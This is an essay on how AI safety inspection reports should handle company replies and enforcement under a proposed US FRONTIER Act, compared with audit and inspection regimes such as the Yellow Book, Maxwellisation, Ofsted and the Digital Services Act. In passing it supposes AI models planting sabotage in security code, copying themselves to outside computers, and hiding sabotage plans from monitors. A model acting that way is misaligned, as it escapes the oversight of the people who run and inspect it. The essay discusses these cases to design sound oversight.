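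A company may promise to hire weekend staff because it agrees with the inspectors or because hiring would be quicker than arguing, so the promise does not show whether it accepts the finding.

### Fairness and accuracy

One reason for a right of reply is fairness. A bad report can drive away customers and invite lawsuits, and it seems wrong to do that to a company without hearing from it first. Cooley, a law firm, warns that findings from the new Illinois audits may be used as evidence in investigations and litigation, and that the reports could guide regulators. Cooley sells help with such audits, but the risk is real because the developer has to publish each report.

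The other reason for a right of reply is accuracy. A report that mistakes drills for real alerts misleads everyone who relies on it, whether or not the company minds.

Fairness and accuracy usually support the same rules, but not always. Suppose a draft report contains ten errors, five that make the company look worse than it is and five that make it look better. If the company points out only the first five, the final report will be fair to the company, but the five remaining errors will all favour it. For the report to be accurate, the company must also have a duty to correct errors in its favour, and employees need a way to report any that managers leave alone.

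Fairness matters most for individuals. A manager whom the report blames for a reckless release may never work in the industry again, whereas a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can survive an unfair paragraph and publish its own account. The manager should have her own right of reply, because the company's lawyers may be willing to let her take the blame.

The two reasons also imply different timing. For accuracy, inspectors should ask about doubtful facts while they are still on site and can recheck the files. Fairness requires only that they hear the company before something happens that it cannot undo. Publication is hard to undo, but giving the government a confidential copy does much less harm, so the government can fairly read the report on the same day as the company.

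### Printing the reply beside the finding

Under the US Government Accountability Office's Yellow Book, auditors should obtain the views and any planned corrective actions of the officials responsible for the audited body, and include them in the report. They usually do this by sending the officials a draft. If the officials comment in writing, the auditors print the comments or a summary. If the officials comment only orally, the auditors write a summary and let them check it.

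If officials disagree with the report, auditors must change it where the officials' comments are valid and supported by evidence, and otherwise explain in the report why they disagree. If officials refuse to comment or take too long, the auditors may issue the report without their comments and note that they gave none. The Government Accountability Office usually gives federal agencies between seven and 30 days to comment.

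In the alerts example, a reader would see the company's argument that the models had no internet access next to the auditors' answer, perhaps that two of the models could reach another machine that had it. The reader would learn more from that exchange than from the finding alone.

This procedure suits the Government Accountability Office because no agency can fire it. A private auditor who hopes for another contract might soften a draft after a single complaint from the company, and outsiders could not distinguish this from an honest correction. One remedy is to disclose whether the conclusions changed, as METR did in its October review. An inspecting body could go further and keep the draft for the government to examine, along with a list of every later change and the reason for it.

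### Maxwellisation

In 1969 the British government appointed inspectors to investigate Pergamon Press, which the publisher Robert Maxwell had built up. They reported in 1971 that he could not be relied on to exercise proper stewardship of a listed company. Maxwell sued, complaining that the inspectors had not shown him their criticisms first. At an early hearing, a judge said the inspectors had virtually committed "business murder".

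But Maxwell lost. The Court of Appeal held in 1974 that inspectors must give a witness a fair chance to answer the allegations against him, but need not show him their provisional conclusions. Officials began to show people the criticisms anyway, a practice that became known as Maxwellisation. After Maxwell died in 1991, it emerged that he had taken hundreds of millions of pounds from his companies' pension funds, which suggests that the inspectors' judgment of him was sound, whether or not their procedure was fair.

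In a process called Maxwellisation, an inquiry sends the relevant extracts in confidence to each person it intends to criticise, and considers the response before it finishes the report. By law, the chair of an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 may not include a significant criticism of anyone who has not had a warning letter and a reasonable opportunity to respond.

The usual complaint about Maxwellisation is that it takes too long. British regulators published their report on the failure of the bank HBOS seven years after the event, in December 2015, and Maxwellisation took up some 14 months of that time, according to Shearman & Sterling's *UK Treasury Committee Commissions Maxwellisation Review* (2016). The *Maxwellisation inquiry* page of the Treasury Committee, a group of members of Parliament, mentions evidence that the HBOS process was unnecessarily long. It also mentions controversy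 over the same practice in the Iraq Inquiry, which took seven years to report. The committee asked the barrister Andrew Green to review the practice. His review preferred the plainer term "representations process", as the committee's chair noted when she questioned him at a hearing (UK Parliament, 2018).

The HBOS case also shows how the process can soften a report. The regulators had to "re-Maxwellise" anyone whom a revised draft criticised more severely, according to a letter quoted in Scottish Financial News' *HBOS collapse report may be delayed to 2016*. They did not have to do so when they made a criticism milder. An author who finds damaging new evidence late must therefore send another round of letters or leave the evidence out, while deleting a criticism causes no delay. This incentive favours the people under criticism, though outsiders cannot tell how much it changed the HBOS report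 because the drafts were confidential.

The regulators also expected that, once they had the replies, they would need consent to publish confidential information, which added a second delay. A faster procedure would handle replies and redactions at the same time.

A 14-month delay would make most reports on a frontier developer useless. Under the FRONTIER Act's six-month cycle, two more reports would be due before the first appeared, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

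### Ofsted and the death of Ruth Perry

In November 2022, Ofsted inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading and decided to lower its grade from "outstanding" to "inadequate" because of failings in safeguarding (protecting pupils from harm). The head teacher, Ruth Perry, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. In December 2023 a coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death, and that parts of it had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity.

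The coroner's concerns included the lack of a clear way to raise problems during an inspection, the confidentiality of the result and the time it took to publish a report. Perry knew the grade for weeks, but the rules limited whom she could tell. Ofsted kept results confidential partly to protect schools while it checked the draft report, but the confidentiality also isolated her.

Ofsted sends each school a draft report, and the school normally has five working days to point out factual errors or make a formal complaint. Ofsted considers these before it publishes the report. A school that is unhappy with Ofsted's response can go to an independent adjudicator, who can examine how Ofsted handled the complaint but cannot overturn the inspectors' judgment.

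Several of these arrangements date from 2024. Ofsted had consulted on its complaints system before the inquest ended. It then encouraged schools to raise problems during the visit, let them call the next day with unresolved concerns, and dropped its internal review of complaints so that schools could go directly to the adjudicator. In response to the coroner, it paused inspections in January 2024 to train its inspectors, set out when a school could ask to pause an inspection, and made clear that heads could share the provisional result with colleagues, family and advisers. In September 2024 it stopped giving state schools a single overall grade.

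Another change that September let inspectors suspend an inspection for up to three months if a school's only serious problem was safeguarding, so that the school could fix the problem before they returned to finish. Caversham had fixed its safeguarding by the summer after its inspection, when Ofsted rated it "good". An AI inspectorate could suspend inspections in the same way, giving a developer time to hire weekend staff, for example, before the inspectors finished their report. The report should still describe the original fault, or companies would learn that they can neglect a safeguard until somebody inspects it.

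These reforms left the final judgment with Ofsted. Durand Academy, a London school that Ofsted had rated inadequate, had earlier challenged the fairness of that arrangement in court, arguing that the complaints procedure of the time gave schools with the worst grades no way to dispute the substance of the judgment. The High Court agreed in 2017, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision a year later because it considered the whole process fair, including the school's chances to respond during the inspection and to comment on the draft. An inspectorate may therefore be able to do without an appeal, at least under English law, if it gives those it inspects a proper chance to respond before the report is final.

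### The timetable in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a much faster procedure for IVO assessments. Suppose it were law and an IVO submitted a report on 1 March that recommended weekend staff and a better monitoring system. The latest possible dates would be:

- 1 March: the developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time.
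- 15 March: the developer sends the IVO a written description of what it has done, or intends to do, to carry out the recommendations.
- 22 March: the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- 31 March: the developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report that includes the IVO's opinion. By the same date it publishes the assessment report, with any redactions, and a summary.

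A shorter cycle applies when an IVO learns something that undermines an earlier report. If it concluded on 1 June that a clean finding no longer held, its supplemental report would be due by 8 June. The developer would have until 15 June to describe its response, and the IVO until 22 June to give its opinion. The developer would have to send both to the Under Secretary by 29 June.

All of the developer's answers concern corrective action. A developer that thinks the monitoring system is already good enough could presumably write that it intends to do nothing and explain why, and the IVO would then judge whether that was adequate. But the bill does not provide for the developer to check a draft or appeal a finding.

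The developer cannot soften a report that the government already has, and no disagreement can delay it for 14 months. The government can also start work on a dangerous fault on the first day.

The drawback is that mistakes go straight to the government and then to the public. If the IVO had counted six drills as real alerts, the developer would have to publish the wrong number, because the bill permits redactions for reasons such as security and trade secrets but not for errors. The bill also doesn't require the IVO to correct a criticism that was wrong from the start. The IVO must issue a supplemental report only if a clean finding no longer holds, if its recommendations are no longer enough, or if something the developer told the Under Secretary after an assessment proves inaccurate or misleading.

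An IVO has some reason to check its facts beforehand because its lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate. The bill does not forbid the IVO from showing the developer a draft, but doing so informally would let the developer argue for changes before any official had seen the original.

The public also can't see most of the exchange that follows. In the regular cycle, the developer must send the Under Secretary the IVO's opinion of its plan, but not the plan itself unless regulations require it. It doesn't have to publish the opinion or the plan. Someone who read the report on 31 March would learn what was wrong on 1 March, but not whether the company had agreed to fix it. The company could add its own defence to the summary it publishes, and the IVO would have no right to answer there.

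Even without a formal appeal, a developer could choose a different IVO for its next assessment. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments, but the developer has no right to demand one, and it gets a formal hearing only if the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order against a model, as the Office of Rep. Trahan explains.

Lawyers may also make the 14-day answers less useful. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but that rule doesn't protect a plan written before any accident. If a developer wrote "we agree that our monitoring is inadequate", a plaintiff might use the sentence against it in a lawsuit, so its lawyers would probably advise it to promise improvements without admitting any fault.

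### Illinois and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives the developer no right to check a draft, publish a comment or appeal. The closest provision requires the auditor to explain any material deviation from the law and the rationale for it, which in practice means asking the company why it happened. The federal bill's compliance audits have a similar requirement and also lack a reply procedure.

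A developer in Illinois may still have more influence over its report than one under the federal IVO scheme. The auditor works for the developer, and no official has to receive the report until the developer sends out the redacted version, up to 30 days after getting it. The auditor and developer could discuss drafts for weeks without anyone else knowing. The Illinois law does forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and in good faith. This ban would cover a misleading reply to an audit.

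California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the company a report, but includes no stage for the company to comment on it. The company has less need to comment, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Only an auditor facing removal from the state's register has the right to contest a decision. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no reply procedure for assessed companies either. Since the scheme is voluntary, a company can ask for a right of reply in its contract with the IVO, though it might also ask for a veto.

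| Procedure | Factual check of a draft | Comment on judgments | Inspectors print the comment | Promise of corrective action | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Book | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| British inquiries | Yes, on relevant extracts | Yes | No | No | Only to a court |
| Ofsted | Yes | Yes, by complaint | No | Not part of the reply | To an adjudicator who cannot change the judgment |
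| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | No | No separate stage | No | Yes, within 14 days | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No | No | No |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | No | No | No | No |

### An urgent, disputed and secret finding

A reply procedure is hardest to design for a finding that is urgent, disputed and dependent on a trade secret. Suppose a developer has a new training method that makes its model reason in very short notes. The company's monitoring system reads those notes for signs of sabotage. An IVO plants 20 simulated sabotage attempts, and the system catches only three. The model is already writing code for the company's own security systems. The developer objects that the IVO tested an old version of the monitor, and that its new version, installed on Tuesday, catches 17 of the 20. It also says that any public explanation of the failure would reveal the training method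 to competitors.

A new test could settle the factual dispute about versions in a day or two. The IVO should use 20 new attempts, because the developer's engineers may have adjusted the monitor to catch the old ones. Even if the new monitor also caught 17 of the new ones, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 percent. Whether that is good enough is a matter of judgment, and that argument can follow the normal timetable.

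The model should stop working on security code until the retest. The developer loses two days of the model's work if it is right, but if the IVO is right, letting the model continue could allow it to plant a flaw that nobody finds for months. A company's right to be heard before the inspectorate acts should depend on how hard the action is to reverse, so a short restriction can come before the company's reply, but publication should come after it.

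Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would receive the report quickly, but the IVO could only recommend the restriction. If the IVO judged that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Otherwise, the developer could keep the model in use and take the full 14 days to reply.

Secrecy is a manageable problem, because the public can learn that the monitor missed 17 of 20 planted attempts without learning why. The explanation can stay in the confidential version, which the Under Secretary would read. If the developer then claims in public that secret evidence proves the IVO wrong, the IVO should be free to state whether it has seen the evidence and whether it has changed its mind.

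If the new monitor passes the retest, the report should keep the original finding, with the correction beside it. Until Tuesday the company relied on a monitor that missed most of the attempts, and readers need to know whether anyone there had noticed.

### A fair procedure that takes 30 days

Both a factual check and a published reply would fit into the FRONTIER Act's 30 days:

1. During the inspection, inspectors put doubtful facts to the staff who know about them, so that they can correct most errors before writing anything.
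2. On day 0, the company and the government receive the same full draft. It does not identify employees who spoke in confidence. Anyone whom it criticises personally receives the relevant passage and may discuss it with a lawyer, a doctor and family.
3. By day 5, the company and those individuals send factual corrections with evidence. The company must also correct any errors it knows of in its own favour.
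4. By day 10, the inspectors finish the report and give the government a list of the changes, with reasons. If they have made a criticism harsher, the person concerned gets two days to answer the new passage, and the rest of the report does not wait.
5. By day 20, the company sends its plan for corrective action and, separately, a comment of limited length on the inspectors' judgments.
6. By day 27, the inspectors answer both.
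7. On day 30, the company publishes the report, its comment, its plan and the inspectors' answers together, with any redactions. If it has sent no comment, the report notes that and appears on time.

If the inspectors found an urgent fault, they would alert the government at once, and the company would have a day or two to correct any factual errors. Temporary restrictions would stay in place while the dispute continued.

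An appeal could use the Under Secretary's existing power to order an extra assessment. The company would have to identify an error that could change the finding, and pay for a second IVO that the Under Secretary chose. The original report would still appear on day 30, marked as disputed. If the second IVO disagreed on a matter of judgment, the company would publish both opinions, since there may be no good reason to prefer the later one.

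Under this procedure, officials would read some errors in the draft and might remember them after the inspectors had corrected them. Inspectors would also have less time for tests because they would have to answer comments. If Congress wanted to add only one thing to the bill, the five-day factual check would be the best choice, because it prevents the clearest injustice and leaves the company little time to negotiate. The Under Secretary might be able to introduce it without an amendment, since the bill already allows regulations on the procedures for reports.

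## Making companies act on the findings

A company can reply to every finding on time and fix nothing. It can also fix a fault and let it return after the inspectors leave. Suppose the developer that left serious weekend alerts unread answers the finding in July by promising to hire weekend reviewers. It hires three people in September. In October the inspectors draw another 100 alerts at random and find that staff read all of them on time, which is good evidence that the company has corrected the fault. In January the company moves two of the three reviewers to a product launch, and unread alerts start to pile up again.

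Even the October result leaves some doubt. If staff still missed 3 percent of alerts, a random sample of 100 would include none of the missed ones about one time in 20. An inspecting body should therefore check again some months later, and close a recommendation only when it has the kind of evidence that revealed the fault. A new policy should not be enough, because this developer already had a policy of reviewing alerts within 24 hours and its staff still missed some.

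### From publicity to suspension

Inspectors and governments can press a company to correct a fault in several ways, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

- Publicity: the report names the fault, and customers, staff and investors read it.
- A duty to comply or explain: the company must either carry out a recommendation or give its reasons for refusing.
- Follow-up inspection: the inspectors return, which costs the company time and may produce a second bad report.
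- Loss of a benefit: an insurer raises its price, a government department ends a contract, or a court stops giving the company credit for having had an audit.
- Fines: the company pays for each violation or each day of delay.
- Suspension: the company must stop the activity until it has corrected the fault.

Publicity can be more effective than its place on the list suggests. In 2009 the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off of roughly $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) compared workplaces near employers just above the cut-off with workplaces near employers just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same reduction. Employers on either side of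 the cut-off were otherwise much alike, so the press releases probably caused the difference.

Those releases worked on other employers, who could easily imagine being next. Frontier developers watch one another closely too, but there are so few of them that a bad report on one may only confirm what the others already knew. Individual customers may not care either. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals is unlikely to stop because its developer left security alerts unread. Publicity would probably matter more to a developer's own researchers, who can easily find other jobs, and to business customers whose data the company holds.

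### Starting low and escalating

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known theory of how to combine these pressures, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, they send a warning, then seek civil penalties, then criminal ones, and at the top they suspend or revoke the company's licence. They move back down when the company starts to cooperate.

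Ayres and Braithwaite argue that officials cannot tell beforehand why a company broke a rule. Some managers made a mistake and would gladly fix it, and a heavy fine would only teach them to hide the next one. Other managers have calculated that breaking the rule is profitable, and they will ignore advice. If officials start with persuasion and escalate when it fails, they can tell from the company's response which kind of manager they are dealing with. Persuasion also takes few resources, so officials can save their lawyers for the stubborn cases. But persuasion works on a calculating manager only if she believes the officials can and will escalate.

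Escalation fails in several situations, and a frontier developer could present most of them:

- The danger will not wait. If a model is copying itself to outside computers, officials have no time for a warning letter. Braithwaite later described starting low as a presumption that officials may set aside when the danger is grave enough.
- Officials cannot see whether the company is cooperating. A developer that promises better monitoring and quietly does nothing gets the lenient treatment meant for an honest one.
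- The pyramid has no middle. If the only step after a polite letter is to shut the company down, officials will usually send another letter.
- Nobody believes in the tip. A government whose own hospitals and armed forces depend on a model will hesitate to suspend it, and the developer knows this.

Officials can also grow too friendly with the company during years of persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite would guard against that by letting a public-interest group see what the officials see and take the company to court on its own.

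### Inspectors who cannot punish

#### Urgent Notification in prisons

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Prisons, which inspects prisons in England and Wales, cannot fine a prison, dismiss its governor or close a wing. It makes recommendations, and by 2016–17 prisons were fully achieving fewer of them than they were failing to achieve.

In November 2017 the prison inspectorate and the Ministry of Justice agreed on a procedure called Urgent Notification for the worst cases. The chief inspector writes to the justice secretary within seven days of the end of an inspection to explain what is wrong, and publishes the letter. The justice secretary then has 28 days to reply in public with a plan. The procedure puts pressure on the one person who controls the money, the staff and the number of prisoners.

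An Urgent Notification can produce quick action. After one was issued about Birmingham prison in August 2018, the government took over the prison from the security company G4S, moved out about 300 prisoners and sent in 30 extra officers. It ended G4S's contract the next year.

But the improvements often do not last. Exeter and Bedford prisons received Urgent Notifications in 2018 and Bristol in 2019, and all three had received a second one by the end of 2023. The procedure is used for the worst prisons, many of them old and overcrowded, so some would have relapsed under any system, and nobody knows how they would have fared without the notifications. Still, a minister can meet the 28-day deadline with a plan and then turn to other problems. Since 2019 the inspectorate has also made short return visits to some prisons, usually eight to 12 months after an inspection, and published how much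 progress each has made on the main concerns.

Urgent Notification suits prisons because the minister who must reply also runs them. A commerce secretary does not run Anthropic or OpenAI, so she could reply within 28 days that she shares the inspectors' concern and still have no means of acting on it.

#### Article 37 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

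The platform then has one month to adopt an implementation report. For each recommendation, it must explain how it will comply, or justify its refusal and describe what it has done instead. It sends the report to the European Commission and the national regulator, and must publish it within three months of receiving the audit. The auditor cannot punish a refusal, but the Commission can fine the platform up to 6 percent of its annual worldwide turnover if the underlying fault breaks the law.

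The platforms published their first audits in late 2024, and most platforms received a negative overall opinion. Failing a single duty is enough for a negative opinion, so a platform can fail while meeting nearly all its duties. If a platform had 60 duties and a 98 percent chance of meeting each one, it would have only about a 30 percent chance of meeting them all. When nearly every platform fails, the overall result doesn't embarrass any of them, and readers have to go through long reports to find the failures that matter.

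Some auditors also declined to give an opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the most important ones. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened two years earlier, before any audit was available. The audits may have led platforms to fix smaller faults without resistance, but it is hard to tell how many, because each platform writes its own implementation report and the next auditor checks it a year later.

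Unlike the American AI schemes, Article 37 still requires a platform that rejects a recommendation to defend its refusal publicly and in writing to an authority that can fine it. A weak defense is then evidence that the platform knew about the fault and chose not to fix it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would punish a company for obstructing an inspection or defying an emergency order, but it provides surprisingly few means of enforcement between these two.

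Section 5 of the bill covers the very large developers, which must retain an IVO. A court could fine such a developer up to $1 million per violation per day if it did not hire an IVO, refused it access, missed the deadlines for replying, refused an extra assessment, failed to publish the report, or misrepresented something material in its own report to the government. These violations do not include failing to carry out a recommended correction.

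Suppose an IVO recommends weekend staff, and the developer replies within 14 days that it doesn't intend to hire any. The IVO responds that this is inadequate, and the developer passes that opinion to the Under Secretary. The developer has then done everything section 5 clearly requires. Six months later, the IVO can make the same recommendation and get the same answer.

#### Looking for a duty elsewhere in the bill

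Section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations" when it extends its requirements to models that a company uses internally. A government lawyer could argue that this implies a duty to take corrective action, because Congress would not have extended an obligation that did not exist. The developer's lawyer would answer that the section only requires the company to describe the corrective action it has taken or plans to take. The developer's argument is stronger, particularly because the list of penalties is so specific.

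Section 3(c)(4) requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". If this means corrective action by developers, the Under Secretary could turn some recommendations into orders. But the clause is in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs hold licences, so it may well be about IVOs that do poor work. Even if it covers developers, it isn't clear that a court could fine one for breaking such a rule, because the penalties in section 5 apply to breaches of named subsections, not of regulations.

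Section 4 is more useful because it requires large and very large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, could also ask a court for an injunction ordering a developer to comply. If a developer's framework promised to review serious alerts within 24 hours, the unread alerts would breach section 4. A single breach lasting the 92 days from 1 March to 31 May could lead to fines of up to $92 million.

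A developer whose framework set no deadline for reviewing alerts would owe no penalty for the same conduct. It would also have a good reason to reject an IVO's advice to add one, since a recommendation becomes enforceable once the developer writes it into its framework. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by setting minimum requirements for all frameworks. If several IVOs found that developers ignored weekend alerts, a new requirement could make every developer set a deadline. But adding a requirement would take months of consultation and would not fix a fault found at only one company.

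#### Extra assessments and the 72-hour referral

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to find out whether a developer had carried out its IVO's recommendations. A developer that refused the assessment would face the daily fine, but one that allowed it would not, even if the assessment found that the developer had ignored the recommendations.

An IVO that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order. The 72 hours run from the IVO's decision, not from the first sign of danger, so an IVO that took three weeks to decide could still meet the deadline.

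The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, these definitions make a foreseeable and material risk imminent if it exists now, even if the disaster itself is years away. A bold Secretary could use this reading to act early. But a court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", and an IVO that wanted to keep its client would have reason to insist on it too.

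*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, points out that only the IVOs have a duty to refer, so the duty covers roughly five companies. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents to the Under Secretary, but nobody has to pass those reports on. The Secretary does not have to act on a referral or explain a decision not to act.

#### Emergency orders

An emergency order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use at a frontier developer of any size. For example, the Secretary could forbid a developer to let a model work on security code unless someone was watching the alerts round the clock. If a correction would end the danger, the order must describe that correction. No other part of the bill clearly lets the government make a company choose between correcting a fault and stopping the activity.

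Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March. Normally the developer would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that there was enough evidence for it. A decision would be due within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April if the developer asked on the last day. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. To renew the final order, the Secretary would need to make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

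The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing, so the developer would be appealing to the department that had issued the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until there was a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose the use of a model for 45 days without any judge reviewing the evidence. The federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order, but only for reasons such as arbitrariness or a breach of law. Suing would not suspend the order.

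These limits on the courts are defensible in a real emergency, since a model that might help to kill thousands of people should not keep running during a court case. They would be much harder to defend if a Secretary used the order against a company that the president disliked. As some protection against that, the bill says the Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must lift an order once the danger has passed. A developer can ask for an order to be lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

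Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years, which would give managers a stronger reason to obey than any company fine.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans, but if the Secretary hesitated, no other department could step in on that ground.

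#### Rival bills

Other proposals give different people the power to stop a model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft Anthropic has shown to members of Congress. Gottheimer's bill for reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA), reported by MeriTalk, is the only one of the four that generally requires a developer to carry out an inspector's recommendations.

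| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The Department of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | After a serious incident |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The NSA, through its recommendations | During a review before release |
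| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | When it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe |

Anthropic's draft would give a developer the most protection from a hasty or political decision, because a judge would see the evidence first. It would also be slower, and Anthropic is itself a company that a judge might have to stop. Under the Lieu and Moran bill, fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, because the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model.

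### What $1 million a day means to a very large developer

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for a very large developer, $5 billion over three years, averages about $4.6 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would take 22 percent of the revenue of a company that only just qualified. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, or about $960 million a day, so the same fine would take about 0.1 percent.

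Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For Alphabet in 2024, the maximum would have been $10.5 billion. The American daily fine would take nearly 29 years to add up to that much.

Revenue shows whether a company can afford a fine, but the fine's effect on its decision depends on the cost of correcting the fault. Suppose a developer would have to delay a release by 30 days to repair a safeguard, at a cost of $20 million a day, or $600 million in total. A fine of $1 million a day would come to $365 million over a year, so ignoring the fault for that year would cost less than repairing it, even if the fine were certain. At $2 million a day, the fines would total $730 million and the repair would cost less. If the correction were instead a weekend rota costing $1 million a year, the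 smaller fine would be more than enough.

Several violations at once would multiply the fine, and being fined may bother managers more than the amount suggests. But when a correction is expensive, an injunction is the more serious threat, because a company can pay a fixed fine instead of making the correction, while a judge can keep raising the penalty for disobeying a court order until the company complies.

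### Pressure under the state laws

Illinois's SB 315 sets penalties according to the seriousness of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's limits are the same, and California's law on safety frameworks caps penalties at $1 million. The federal bill counts each day as a separate violation. If an Illinois court treated the 92 days of unread alerts as one first violation, it could impose at most $1 million, compared with $92 million under the federal bill.

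The Illinois auditor recommends improvements but cannot require them. As in the federal bill, a developer that ignores a recommendation risks a penalty only if it is also breaking the law or its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) criticizes several developers' frameworks for promises too vague to audit, such as "we may also solicit external expert input". A developer cannot break that promise, and a court cannot enforce it, because it doesn't commit the developer to anything. The center wants other states to set standards for what a framework must contain. Those standards would also help with enforcement.

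California relies on a benefit, the modest weight SB 813 gives an audit in court, instead of a penalty. A completed audit may still put pressure on a company to correct faults, because AB 1405 requires the report to list remedies for each deficiency and the auditor to keep it for at least ten years. If the company ignored a remedy and the fault later hurt someone, the report would be strong evidence for the plaintiff. Mondaq also advises investors to ask which faults a company has left unresolved, so ignoring a finding could make it harder to raise money.

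This pressure falls only on companies that volunteer for an audit, and those with the worst faults have the least reason to volunteer. California could improve the bargain by giving a company credit in court only if it had carried out the remedies or recorded good reasons for refusing. Connecticut's pilot of independent verification could show whether companies that accept an audit also act on its findings.

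### Does inspection change what companies do?

The best evidence that inspections can make companies safer comes from California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace-safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost sales, cut jobs or were more likely to close.

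Because the agency chose which firms to inspect at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors visiting firms that were about to improve anyway. The study does not show why injuries fell. Some managers may have feared a fine, while others may not have noticed a hazard, such as an unguarded saw, until an inspector pointed it out.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in Gujarat with a more discouraging result. It was separate from the audit experiment described earlier but involved the same pollution regulator and some of the same researchers. The regulator roughly doubled inspections at a random half of 960 industrial plants. Inspectors found more violations at these plants, but the plants improved their compliance only slightly, and their average pollution did not clearly fall.

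Duflo and colleagues' main explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest ones ten times. The extra visits were random, so most of them found ordinary violations, which the regulator rarely punished. Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections at plants the regulator chose would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

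An inspectorate can visit every developer when there are five very large ones, but it would still have to choose which systems to inspect within each company. The Gujarat result suggests that it should spend most of its time on the systems it already suspects. A few random checks would still help it find faults that nobody suspected.

The other lesson from Gujarat applies more directly to AI developers. Plants there learned that an ordinary violation led to a letter and little else. Developers would learn the same under the FRONTIER Act if they ignored a recommendation or two and nothing happened.

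California's result probably applies best to faults that are cheap to fix and that managers had overlooked. A rich company has less excuse than a small sawmill for leaving those unfixed. But a developer's most important faults may be ones that its managers already know about and have chosen not to fix, because fixing them would delay a release while a competitor moved ahead. Neither experiment shows whether inspection without a serious penalty can change such a decision, and five companies are too few for an experiment that could show it.

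### Filling the gap before an emergency

Fathom otherwise praises the FRONTIER Act but names this gap as a priority for improving the bill. It does not specify which tools it wants the government to have. Lau and colleagues list changes in Trahan's planned revision of the bill, and none of them is a duty to carry out recommendations, although the full text has not yet been published.

The sponsors may have left out such a duty for a good reason. An IVO is a private company, and its recommendations may be wrong. For example, an IVO might recommend that a developer train its model never to write down plans for sabotage. The model might then keep making plans without writing them down, leaving the developer's monitors nothing to read. If the law made every recommendation binding, the developer would have to train the model this way even if doing so made it more dangerous.

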